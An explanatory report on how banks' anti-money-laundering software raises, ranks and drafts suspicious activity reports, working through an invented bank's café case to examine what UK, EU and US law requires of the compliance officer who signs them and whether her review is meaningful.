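# Human review of algorithmic money-laundering alerts and the compliance officer's sign-off

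## How a transaction becomes a signed report

Money laundering is disguising criminal proceeds as honest income. Someone who earns cash from drugs or fraud deposits it in bank accounts, moves it through companies and across borders until its origin is hard to trace, and then spends it. Most of these transfers look like ordinary payments, and each bank sees only those that pass through its own accounts.

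Nearly every country requires its banks to watch for suspected money laundering and report it to a national body, the financial intelligence unit (FIU). The report is called a suspicious activity report (SAR) or, in many countries, a suspicious transaction report. A large bank handles too many payments for people to read, so software monitors them and issues alerts, and staff work out which alerts point to suspicious activity. A named employee, the signing officer, then decides whether to send a report to the authorities. Software can now also rank the alerts, propose an outcome for each and write the report, so it is unclear how much of the final decision the officer still makes.

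### One payment, step by step

Tarn Bank is an invented retail bank. One of its customers runs a café whose account takes in about £15,000 a month, nearly all of it from card sales. On a Tuesday, £48,000 arrives from a building-supplies company that has never paid the café before. On Wednesday morning, £46,500 leaves for a company account abroad.

Most monitoring happens after the money has moved, Redhead (2021) found in *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, which drew on 63 interviews with people in compliance, regulation, law enforcement and related fields. Payment systems send their records to the monitoring software in daily, weekly or monthly batches. The software compares them with rules (such as a sudden large credit, or money that leaves as fast as it came) and sometimes with the past activity of the customer or similar customers. The café's payments match two rules, so the software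 issues an alert. In a sense, people made this decision months earlier, when they chose the rules and set the thresholds.

The alert goes to an analyst, who must close it or escalate it based on the payments, the customer's file and perhaps an internet search. In the largest banks these first-level teams are big and often offshore, and managers tend to fill them with new graduates. A former investigator told Redhead that the work was "like drinking from a fire hose".

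The analyst reviewing the café's alert escalates it, and an investigator opens a case. She pulls two years of transactions, looks up the building-supplies company (four months old, no website) and may write to the customer to ask what the payment was for. She can close the case, request a new background check on the customer, or recommend a report. Large banks split this work between two levels and assign their most experienced people to the upper one.

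The signing officer receives the case file, the recommendation and often a draft report, and decides whether the facts amount to the kind of suspicion that a bank is legally required to report. If they do, the SAR goes to the FIU; otherwise, someone writes down why not. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020), a notice from the US FIU, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), divides the path from monitoring to filing into six stages. For the later stages, it estimates roughly 20 minutes of staff time to consider whether a new case merits a report and 25 minutes to record the reasons when it does not. Real cases are less orderly, according to the notice, since a reviewer may send one back for more facts or another draft.

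Nobody at Tarn Bank decides whether the café owner laundered money. The bank reports a suspicion to the FIU, which then makes its own selection. FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual report 2025* (2026) describes how the Dutch unit analyses incoming transactions, declares some of them suspicious, and compiles those into case files for the investigative services, which pursue them according to their own priorities. The UK's unit, part of the National Crime Agency, receives, analyses and passes on the intelligence in SARs, according to the agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025).

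### The signing officer and the duty of silence

The officer's title varies. The term in UK law is "nominated officer", and many British banks use "Money Laundering Reporting Officer". In the EU, the compliance officer has this role. In US banks, the BSA officer has it, a title named after the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, although some banks leave the decision to a committee.

In a small firm, the compliance officer may review every alert alone. In a large firm, the officer sees only the cases that remain after two or three earlier reviews, not the alerts that an analyst closed within five minutes. The officer therefore signs the reports, but more junior staff make most of the decisions not to report, without the officer's signature.

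Nobody in this chain may tell the café owner about a report, because a launderer who hears of one would move the money. In the UK, telling the customer is a crime called tipping off, which carries up to two years in prison. EU law also forbids a bank and its staff from telling the customer or outsiders that a report has gone or will go to the FIU. In the US, the ban is in 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(2), and FinCEN's *Supporting Statement* for the SAR form lists an exception only for official duties.

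An investigator can still ask a customer what a payment was for, as banks do every day, so long as the question does not reveal a report. But a customer who does not know about a report cannot correct a mistake in it, so any challenge to the facts before filing has to come from inside the bank.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false alert, one on activity that does not merit a report, can pass every stage and lead to a suspicious activity report (SAR). The bank can also miss a case that merits a report, either because someone closes the alert or because the software never flags the activity.

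Suppose the £48,000 was a refund for a cancelled renovation, and the £46,500 paid a foreign firm for a new kitchen. If Tarn Bank reports it, much of the harm falls on the café owner, who may face delayed payments, intrusive questions or a closed account and will get no proper explanation. The Netherlands Court of Audit recorded such complaints from Dutch customers. The FIU and the police also have one more weak report to read. The bank spends staff time on the report, though how much is disputed. FinCEN puts it at 1.98 hours per SAR. A commenter who surveyed 15 banks, each with at least $100 billion in assets, put it at 21.41 hours, and FinCEN replied that a figure from such large banks was unlikely to hold for the rest.

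A missed case first harms the victims of the underlying crime, who have no way of knowing that a bank held the evidence. The bank suffers only if somebody finds out, but the harm can then be severe. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists over $1.3 billion in civil penalties for breaches of the Bank Secrecy Act, and failure to report is one such breach.

An unnecessary report rarely causes trouble for a compliance officer, but a missing one can end the officer's career. This predictably leads to defensive reporting, in which officers file reports to avoid blame even when they have little real suspicion. Redhead found that regulatory pressure pushes banks toward defensive reporting, and quotes the intelligence scholar Michael Herman: "underestimation is less readily forgiven than overestimation."

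Banks also get little chance to learn from either error. A US bank that files a SAR typically hears nothing more, according to the American Bankers Association, which lobbies for more feedback. One of Redhead's interviewees pointed out that launderers "don't leave a calling card", whereas a defrauded customer rings the bank.

### How many alerts, how many reports

The US and UK authorities count reports but not alerts, so figures for false alerts come from the industry, and they are old. FinCEN said in its 2020 notice that it lacked the detailed information to estimate even the cost of the alert stages.

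Drawing on consultancy surveys and interviews, Redhead estimated that roughly 70 to 95% of alerts are false and 2 to 10% end in a report. In a 2018 consultancy survey that Redhead cites, 14% of alerts in retail banking ended in a report, compared with 5% for corporate customers and 0.2% in capital markets. When staff rather than software raise the alert, the estimated share that end in a report rises to between 50 and 60%, presumably because the person has already done some checking.

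The best single data set is *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of US banks published in 2018 by the Bank Policy Institute, a banking lobby. The participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 SARs, or about 4 reports for every 100 alerts. The true ratio was probably lower, because the alert count covers only money laundering while the SAR count includes fraud. At the thirteen banks that provided the figure, an average of 42% of cases, meaning alerts that had passed the first check, became SARs. Most discarded alerts are therefore dropped at the first check, when the reviewer has the least time and evidence.

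A deeper problem with all of these rates is that the industry counts an alert as false when an investigator decides it is, so an alert that a tired analyst wrongly closes is also counted as false. A rate of 90% therefore shows how often reviewers dismissed alerts but not how often they were right.

The number of reports is better documented. FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before and about 2.75 million in calendar 2019. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes* give 866,616 for the UK between April 2024 and March 2025, more than four in five of them from the banking sector, which here includes building societies and e-money firms. In nearly 58,000 of the UK reports, the sender also asked for consent to go ahead with a transaction. The UK total was slightly higher the year before, at 872,048, according to AAT Comment, an accountancy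 news site.

The benefit of the reports is harder to measure. In the 2017 survey, the banks that kept track said that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their SARs. That figure probably understates their use, since investigators can search the database without contacting the bank, and FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of its reports in fiscal 2025. Search counts don't measure results, but some results are known. About a tenth of the investigations that the US tax authority's criminal branch opened that year began with a SAR. The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that SARs had helped to deny criminals £230.4 million in assets in the year ending 2023, 36% of the national total. Some reports therefore matter a great deal, but a bank has little way of knowing in advance which ones will.

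Tarn Bank's software raises 10,000 alerts a month, of which 500, or 5%, concern activity that merits a report. That rate is within Redhead's range and close to the American survey's. The 500 is an assumption, since Tarn Bank is hypothetical. A real bank knows only how many reports it filed, not how many alerts merited one. The 10,000 alerts also exclude any activity the software failed to flag.

Even if analysts and investigators sent the officer exactly the right 500 cases, the officer would have to decide about 24 each working day. At 20 minutes each, that would take eight hours and leave no time for other work.

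### Where the software acts

Numbers like these explain why banks want software to do more than raise alerts. It can now act at five points.

| What the software does | Where in the workflow | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Flags a transaction or customer | Monitoring | Sets the rules, reads the alerts |
| Ranks the alerts | The analysts' queue | Starts at the top; the bottom waits or gets less time |
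| Recommends "close" or "escalate" | The screen of the analyst, investigator or officer | Accepts or rejects the recommendation |
| Closes an alert (automatic closure) | Before any analyst sees it | Nothing, unless someone samples the closures later |
| Drafts the report | Before the signature | Checks, edits and signs the text |

Flagging is decades old, and in 2021 Redhead was already describing software that sorts alerts by priority. It is less clear how far banks have gone since. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025) reviewed research from 2020 to 2024 and reported that replacing fixed rules with machine learning was still more an aspiration than a reality. Staffing plans suggest a quicker change. DutchNews (2026) reported that the big Dutch banks said in October 2025 that they expected to shed around 2,600 anti-money-laundering jobs within two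 years as AI takes over routine work. Eight Dutch banks had the equivalent of 13,000 full-time staff on this work in 2024.

Firms appear to have automated part of SAR drafting by 2019. When FinCEN sampled the longer SAR narratives that two of the largest non-bank filers sent that year, it found that 94% owed their length to lists of transactions that the firms appeared to have tracked automatically. Only 6% seemed to have taken more analysis. Language models can now write the explanation around the list as well. Richards, a practitioner who spoke to Thomson Reuters, expects AI agents to guarantee more SARs, "not necessarily better and fewer". This is one person's forecast on the site of a company that sells compliance software, but it fits firms' incentive to report defensively, because easier drafting removes one of the few deterrents to filing an unnecessary report. Ten filers accounted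 for nearly half of all US SARs in 2019, so a change of method at a handful of firms could quickly alter a large part of what the FIU receives.

### Rubber-stamping and meaningful review

Suppose Tarn Bank's software has ranked the café's alert near the top, recommended escalation and drafted a report. The analyst and the investigator have both agreed with the recommendation, and the officer now has the draft on her screen.

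In one scenario, the compliance officer has thirty reports to clear by five o'clock. She reads the draft, finds it fluent and in the right format, and signs it after 50 seconds without opening the account or the case file. She would also have signed if the draft had made an innocent transaction, such as one explained by a cancelled renovation, sound just as suspicious.

In the other version, she opens the account history and looks for earlier dealings with the building-supplies company. She checks the company's age in the company register because the draft relies on it. The file shows that the investigator asked the owner about the payment and got a vague answer. She signs after twelve minutes. If the owner had produced a refund agreement that matched the amounts, she would have closed the case, which the bank's rules allow her to do on her own authority.

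The financial intelligence unit (FIU) receives the same report whether the compliance officer rubber-stamps it or meaningfully reviews it. Rubber-stamping is approving a report without having examined the matter enough to have decided otherwise. In a meaningful review, the officer has the evidence, time, competence and authority to reach a different result, and uses them. An officer's agreement with the software is not enough to distinguish the two, because a careful officer will often agree with a good recommendation.

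A high accuracy score doesn't show that an analyst reviews alerts well. An analyst at Tarn Bank who closed all 10,000 alerts without reading any would be right 95% of the time but would miss every case that merited a report.

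## What the law asks of the officer who signs

An analyst who closed every alert would soon put Tarn Bank in breach of the law, because a bank must report what it suspects. It is less clear whether the 50-second signature also breaks the law, because legislators wrote the duty to report before software could draft a report. The newer rules on automated decisions are in separate statutes, and most of them concern the customer's account, not the report.

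### The threshold for a report

In the UK the duty to report falls on individuals. Under section 330 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, bank staff commit an offence if they know or suspect that someone is laundering money, or have reasonable grounds to, and do not report it, normally to the bank's nominated officer. Under section 331, a nominated officer who receives such a report and has the same knowledge, suspicion or reasonable grounds commits a separate offence by failing to tell the National Crime Agency.

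The EU and the US both place the reporting duty on the bank, in almost the same words. The EU duty is in *Article 69 Reporting of suspicions* (2024) of *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), which applies from July 2027 and replaces rules that each member state had implemented in its own way. The US duty is in 31 CFR 1020.320, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (eCFR).

| | UK, sections 330 and 331 | EU, Article 69 | US, 31 CFR 1020.320 |
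|---|---|---|---|
| Who must know or suspect | The employee or the officer | The bank | The bank |
| Smallest amount | None | None | $5,000 |
| Deadline | As soon as practicable | Promptly | 30 days after detecting the facts, or up to 60 if there is no suspect |
| The signing officer's part | Decides, and may commit an offence by not reporting | Sends the report | Not mentioned |

American examiners also expect reports on some other crimes, including insider abuse of any amount, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank supervisors share.

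Under all three laws, a bank or officer can be at fault without suspecting anything, if the facts gave reason to suspect. Suppose the café's file shows that the building-supplies company is four months old and that the owner gave a vague answer about the payment. Tarn Bank's officer closes the case without reading the file because the software recommended closure. She suspects nothing, but the file may well contain reasonable grounds for suspicion, and that can be enough for an offence under section 331.

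An employee who suspected nothing, and whose employer had not provided the prescribed training, is not guilty under section 330. Section 331 has no equivalent defence for the nominated officer. But she can still plead a reasonable excuse, and a court must consider whether she followed guidance that the Treasury had approved.

None of these provisions punishes an officer for reporting on too little. The US rule even encourages it by letting a bank voluntarily report any transaction it believes relevant to a possible violation, and the law shields the bank and its staff from liability for doing so. In the UK, an officer who hasn't read the file therefore risks prosecution for deciding not to report, but not for signing a report, at least under these sections. The law, like officers' worries about their careers, encourages defensive reporting.

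### Whether a score can be a suspicion

British courts have set a low threshold for suspicion. Under *R v Da Silva*, a criminal appeal quoted in Macfarlanes' *The London Litigation Letter* (2012), the person must see a "more than fanciful" possibility that the facts are as suspected. General unease is not enough, but the suspicion can be hazy and thinly supported. In *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank*, the Court of Appeal held that a suspicion can count even without reasonable grounds. The Law Commission, the UK body that recommends legal reforms, found the concept's vagueness troubling and gave it a chapter in its consultation paper, *Anti Money Laundering: the SARs Regime*.

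Taken literally, the test could apply to every alert Tarn Bank receives, because one alert in 20 concerns activity that merits a report, and a 5% chance is more than fanciful. If an alert were enough by itself, the bank would have to send all 10,000 to the National Crime Agency each month, including 9,500 about activity that didn't merit a report. A more sensible reading is that the officer must suspect the particular customer, and she can't learn anything about the café from the alerting software's error rate.

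The argument gets harder to make as the software improves. If nine in ten alerts with a certain score had turned out to merit a report, an officer who knew this could hardly say that the score gave her no grounds for suspicion. The score still would not amount to her own suspicion until she had thought about it, because it is a calculation and *Da Silva* concerns what a person thinks, but she could be at fault for ignoring it.

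A recent amendment suggests that Parliament takes seriously the possibility that a search result alone could give staff reasonable grounds for suspicion. Since February 2026, section 330 has exempted staff from the duty to report if their only grounds came from answering an "eligibility verification notice", which the government uses to make banks search their accounts for signs of wrongly paid benefits. The exemption would have little purpose if such a search could never provide reasonable grounds, though drafters sometimes add exemptions out of caution.

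EU law requires a bank to check more. Under Article 69, a suspicion must be based on matters such as the customer's characteristics, the size and pattern of the transactions, and the origin or destination of the money. The list also includes any other circumstance known to the bank, which is broad enough to cover a score. But the bank must also assess the activity against every relevant fact it knows or possesses. A score calculated from payments alone omits the café owner's answer to the investigator and any refund agreement in the file, so a bank that relied on the score alone would not have done the assessment.

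One branch of the US rule covers transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose or are unusual for the customer. It applies when the bank knows of no reasonable explanation "after examining the available facts", including the transaction's background and possible purpose. A bare score can't satisfy that requirement either. However, the rule does not specify who examines the facts, and its wording does not forbid a bank from using a language model. A model that read the café's whole file and searched for innocent explanations might do so more thoroughly than a hurried analyst.

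### Whose suspicion it is

In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), the English High Court considered whose suspicion counts. The bank had reported its suspicions about a customer, Jayesh Shah, and delayed his payments while it waited for the authorities' consent. Shah claimed to have lost more than $300 million as a result. The Court of Appeal had refused in 2010 to dismiss the claim without a trial, so HSBC had to prove that someone at the bank had actually suspected him.

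The man who made the reports had no formal appointment at the HSBC company that held Shah's account. According to Comsure, a compliance consultancy, HSBC had nominated another officer, who had delegated receiving and sending reports to him. The judge nevertheless treated his suspicion as the bank's, since in practice he alone reported suspicious activity. CMS's *Banks' obligations to customers are subject to money laundering reporting requirements* calls him the "de facto" reporting officer and advises banks to make a formal appointment for every company in a group.

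The judge also looked at how the man worked. He controlled the decisions to report, made them autonomously and used his own judgement, according to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. Tarn Bank's officer would struggle to show the same if she had signed the café's report after 50 seconds. If asked in court what she had suspected and why, she could truthfully say only that the software had recommended a report and that she had no reason to disagree.

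Such a trial is now less likely because Parliament has since given protection from civil claims to reports that seek consent and are made in good faith. The case is still a useful account of what an officer may do before signing. Comsure reads it as approving an officer who brings "fresh eyes" to a colleague's concern, asks questions and reviews the customer's information before forming a view. But the officer has no duty to investigate extensively, and she must report once she suspects. English law therefore allows the twelve-minute review described earlier but does not clearly require it.

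The British offences apply only when information has come to a person. If software closes an alert before anyone sees it, there may be no employee who had the information and failed to pass it on, although separate regulations require the bank to have adequate controls. EU banks don't have this gap, because Article 69 covers information in the bank's possession whether or not anybody has read it.

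Sending the software's cases straight to the officer, without analysts, would change her legal duties less than it seems. Section 331 covers information that reached her through a colleague's disclosure, and a message from software arguably doesn't count as one. But section 330 would still apply to her, as it does to everyone else who works in the bank.

### The account and the report under Article 76

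In the EU regulation, *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) addresses decisions made by software. Its fifth paragraph allows banks to adopt decisions that result from automated processes or AI systems, subject to three conditions.

- The system may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer checks, which also covers the monitoring of transactions.
- Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.
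- The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and may challenge it, "except in relation to a report as referred to in Article 69".

This article requires human intervention in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction for someone without an account, and to increase or reduce the checks on a customer. It does not list decisions to report or to close an alert. A bank in Dublin would therefore need a person to approve lighter checks on the café, but under this article its software could dismiss an alert about the café unaided. If the software closed alerts so freely that a group of customers went effectively unmonitored, a supervisor could argue that the bank had reduced its checks on them without the required human intervention. The EU's anti-money-laundering authority has also drafted guidelines on monitoring, which a later section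 covers.

The regulation also doesn't expressly give the compliance officer the decision on a report. Article 69 requires the officer to "transmit" the information to the FIU. It also requires the bank to protect the officer, and any employee involved, from retaliation. This protection matters for an officer who rejects a recommendation her managers want her to accept, but it doesn't oblige her to examine recommendations.

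Suppose the Dublin bank reports the café and a week later closes its account on the same facts. The closure requires a person's involvement, and the café owner can in principle demand an explanation and dispute the decision. The owner has no such rights over the report, which requires no meaningful human intervention.

The bank may be unable to explain the closure fully, because giving the true reason might reveal the report. It is unclear how much the bank can withhold, because the exception could cover only the decision to report or also later decisions that depended on the report. If it covers only the decision to report, the bank would still owe the owner an answer about the closure. Without mentioning a report, it could perhaps say that a large payment did not fit the business and nobody had explained it.

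American regulators have recently encouraged this kind of answer. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a joint statement of 2 September in which five agencies, including FinCEN, restated that banks may share the facts underlying a report as long as they do not reveal the report itself. For example, a bank may tell a customer that an account closure might relate to suspected fraud.

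The secrecy also affects how the bank should review the closure. A report requires only suspicion, which is weak grounds for closing a business's bank account. If the person who approves the closure treats the report as proof, her review adds nothing. She needs to re-examine the facts and ask whether they justify closure even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

Article 76 also requires a bank that uses data on crimes to have procedures that distinguish allegations, investigations, proceedings and convictions. If software drafting the case file reported a newspaper's allegation against the café owner as a conviction, that would be a legal problem as well as a factual error.

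### Automated decisions in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Article 76(5) appears to be such an authorisation.

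Losing a bank account is plainly significant. It is debatable whether a report to the FIU is significant in the same sense, because the report can start an investigation but is not a decision about the customer. The GDPR also protects only people, so if the café is a company, it has no rights under Article 22, whereas Article 76(5) gives any customer the right to an explanation and to challenge the decision.

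Under guidelines that European data protection regulators adopted in 2018, a bank cannot avoid Article 22 merely by adding a person at the end of the process. Human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023 (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have had no way to get the score explained, because the lender didn't know how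 it worked and the agency would have had no duty to tell her.

The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning could apply to a company that sells money-laundering scores to banks. If a bank closed nearly every account above a certain score, the seller might already have made the decision, legally speaking. However, the court's phrase concerns how much the bank relies on the score and doesn't address how carefully anyone checks it.

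In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the same court ruled on what such a person can learn. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result might. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

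Telling customers which facts would have changed the result would also help money launderers avoid detection, so banks have to disclose less to customers here than in credit scoring. They can still give that explanation to the compliance officer. If a bank cannot tell her which payments produced the score and what would have lowered it, she does not have enough information to disagree with the score.

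The UK has since rewritten its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate significant decisions more freely, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. People keep the right to be told about such a decision, to comment on it, to obtain human intervention and to contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

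The act does not define "meaningful" beyond that, although ministers may add detail by regulation. The UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI, first written before the act, is more specific. It says reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They should consider all the available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. An officer who read only the software's draft before agreeing to close the café owner's account would fall short of that guidance.

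### Whether the EU AI Act treats monitoring as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties, including human oversight, on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Commentators disagree about whether anti-money-laundering monitoring is high-risk, but the text fairly clearly supports the view that ordinary monitoring by a bank is not.

Software that looks for suspicious payments is not high-risk under point 5(b) of Annex III, the act's list of high-risk uses, because it does not evaluate creditworthiness. Point 5(b) covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Some readers conclude that monitoring must be high-risk because laundering is not fraud and so falls outside the exception, but an exception only removes things from the category it belongs to. Recital 58 supports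 this reading, though it does not mention laundering. Under that recital, systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk.

The list also covers some uses by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities, but a bank that monitors its own customers to meet a legal duty is not normally acting on an authority's behalf. Recital 59 excludes even FIUs from the law enforcement category when they carry out administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law. Monitoring software could fall within the list if a bank used its scores in loan decisions, because the software would then help to judge creditworthiness.

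Article 14, on human oversight, is therefore not binding on most monitoring software, but it describes a reviewer's position in more detail than any other provision in these laws. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

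These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed the timetable after delays to the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. Parliament and the Council had both sought a new date of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

Two other parts of the amendment matter to banks even when their software is not high-risk. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that staff understood it sufficiently, but now have the weaker duty of taking measures to support that understanding. The amendment also lets them process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. A bank could use such data to check whether its software flags customers of one ethnic group more often than other customers with similar payments.

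### FinCEN's proposed rule

US law has no general equivalent of GDPR Article 22 or the AI Act. The most relevant new text is a rule FinCEN (2026) proposed in April to reform banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. It encourages banks to consider machine learning and generative AI but requires no particular technology. Banks that experiment responsibly would face no extra risk of serious supervisory or enforcement action solely for using these tools.

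Using AI could count in a bank's favour under the proposal described in FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026). When deciding whether to act against a bank, the director would consider whether it uses innovative tools, such as AI, that demonstrate its programme's effectiveness. The proposal's discussion of AI sets no standard for how a person should check the software's output.

Under the banking regulators' 2011 guidance on model risk, banks test and challenge the models they rely on. FinCEN shares the industry's concern that this guidance may be too burdensome and a poor fit for illicit finance, and has asked for comments. If regulators relaxed the guidance without replacing it, banks would have less outside pressure to find out how often their software was wrong, at the same time as they gained a reason to use more of it.

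The proposal is firmer about the officer. In FinCEN's view, she must be qualified and "not overburdened with other responsibilities". She should have decision-making power over the programme, enough standing in the bank to make it work, independence, and adequate staff and technology. She must be located in the US, though staff abroad could do some of the work.

This describes an officer who could review reports meaningfully, but doesn't require her to do so for each one. Tarn Bank's officer might have no other responsibilities and still have too many cases to think about each one. FinCEN does warn against "paper programs" that look compliant but do not achieve the intended results. If a bank's programme is properly designed, supervisors would generally take serious action only over significant or systemic failures to carry it out. Those might include a review that the bank's procedures required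 but nobody performed, if managers ignored warnings about it, but probably not a handful of unread reports.

None of this was yet in force in autumn 2026. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July, and Morrison Foerster still described the programme rules as proposals on 26 October. FinCEN intends its rule to take effect 12 months after it issues a final version, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to "Fundamentally Reform" BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). The earliest likely date is therefore late 2027.

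### What these texts mean by meaningful review

The laws on human review agree most clearly that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to reach a different result. They agree less uniformly that she needs information beyond the system's recommendation. They differ in which decisions they cover.

| Text | What it covers | What it expects of the person | Does it require human review of the report? |
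|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 76(5) | Accepting, refusing or keeping customers; one-off transactions; level of checks | Intervention that ensures an accurate and appropriate decision | No |
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Solely automated decisions with significant effects on people | Authority, competence and attention to all relevant data | Unsettled |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions about people | Meaningful involvement, judged partly by the role of profiling | Unsettled |
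| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk uses, which ordinary monitoring is not | Understanding, training and the power to override | No |
| FinCEN's proposed rule | The bank's whole programme | A qualified officer with authority, resources and no conflicting duties | Not expressly |

The table omits the UK's reporting offences because they penalise only a failure to report and don't regulate review directly. They are still the rules most relevant to the officer's sign-off, since they depend on what the officer suspected or had grounds to suspect.

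These texts are least detailed about time. FinCEN comes closest to addressing it when it warns about overburdened officers, but none of the texts sets a minimum time for a case or a maximum number of cases per day. They also don't generally require a bank to show that a reviewer used her authority. Tarn Bank could appoint a well-trained officer and give her full access to every file and the power to reject any recommendation, and she could still sign 500 times a month without opening any of the files.

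## What the software hands to the reviewer and how often it is wrong

An officer who does not open the files depends on what the software displays, which may be the name of a rule, a score, a place in a queue, a list of reasons, a recommendation or a finished report. Each of these leaves out part of the case, and some errors can be found only by looking at the account itself.

### Rules, scores and queues

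A rule compares payments with a limit that someone at the bank has chosen. Suppose one of the two rules behind the café's alert matches any credit of more than three times the account's usual monthly income, and the other matches any account that loses at least 90% of a large credit within two days. The £48,000 was 3.2 times the usual £15,000, and 97% of it had gone by Wednesday. The arithmetic is right, but both rules would match whether the money was laundered or was a refund for a cancelled renovation.

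The alert also omits payments that stayed under the limits. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) describes how criminals learned to keep payments just below a threshold or spread money over several accounts. It adds that banks often left a customer's profile unchanged for years after opening the account. If the café had started catering for weddings but Tarn Bank's file still described a small café, a legitimate payment could look unusual. The analyst couldn't tell from the alert that the file was out of date.

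A single bank's rules also don't cover the money's whole route. *AMLgentex* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) simulated payments among 12 financial institutions, and some of the laundering schemes ran through seven of them.

A risk score usually comes from a statistical model trained on past alerts. In *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*, Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023) built several such models from 20,000 alerts at Spar Nord, a Danish bank. They sorted each customer's transactions into eight groups (card, cash, international or wire, each in or out) and calculated seven statistics for each group, such as the number of payments and the largest amount. The models turned these 56 numbers into a score for how closely an alert resembled those the bank had reported.

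When the best model scored a randomly chosen pair of alerts, one reported and one dismissed, it scored the reported one higher about three times in four. Guessing would do so half the time. The researchers did not tune the models, so a bank could probably do better. But the 56 numbers include nothing about who sent or received the money, so a model like this would give the café the same score whether the building-supplies company was four months or forty years old.

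A score that looks like a percentage may not be the actual chance that an alert merits a report. In SynthAML, the artificial data set that Jensen and colleagues generated from the Spar Nord alerts and published, about 17% of alerts ended in a report. Suppose a model's percentages were accurate on data like that. At Tarn Bank, only 5% of alerts merit a report. If nothing else differed, the odds implied by each score would have to be multiplied by (5/95) ÷ (17/83), or about 0.26, so a score of 50% would mean a chance of only about 20%.

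Scores can also go out of date without looking any different. When Östman and colleagues switched their simulated launderers to new patterns, models trained on the old patterns became less accurate, though the decline was not steady.

A ranking is a list of alerts sorted by score. Tarn Bank gets about 480 alerts each working day, so one of them is always at the top, even on a day when hardly any merit a report. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the scores are. The second alert may score nearly as high as the first or only half as high.

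Innocent accounts can outnumber guilty ones well before the bottom of a ranked list. In one of Östman and colleagues' tests, with 60% of the accounts labelled, precision averaged about 15% at the settings that caught more than 60% of the launderers, so a reviewer would have examined five or six innocent accounts for every guilty one. The researchers deliberately made the data difficult, so this is not an estimate for a typical bank.

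### Explanations by contributing factors

Some software lists the factors that raised or lowered an alert's score. A common method, SHAP, takes the difference between that score and the average across all alerts and divides it among the model's inputs. Each input's share is the change in the score when that input is added, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be added.

For the café, the result might look like this:

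- average score: 0.05
- money left within a day: +0.31
- size of the credit: +0.22
- foreign destination: +0.08
- long account history: −0.04
- the café's score: 0.62

The figures add up exactly, which makes the list look complete, but it covers only the model's calculation and can leave out facts about the payment. For example, if the owner has a refund agreement and the model has no input for such documents, the list omits the agreement instead of showing it with a zero.

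The list also doesn't show why a factor affects the score. Foreign payments may raise it because launderers often send money abroad, or because past analysts were wary of foreign names. The list would show +0.08 in either case.

### What "close" and "escalate" conceal

The bank picks a cut-off score, and the software recommends escalation for every alert that scores above it. An alert just above the cut-off gets the same recommendation as one far above it. A recommendation to close also doesn't show the reviewer how many missed cases the bank accepted when it chose the cut-off.

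Suppose Tarn Bank's software recommends escalation for 90% of the 500 alerts that merit a report and for 10% of the 9,500 that don't.

| Recommendation | Merits a report | Does not merit a report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Close | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

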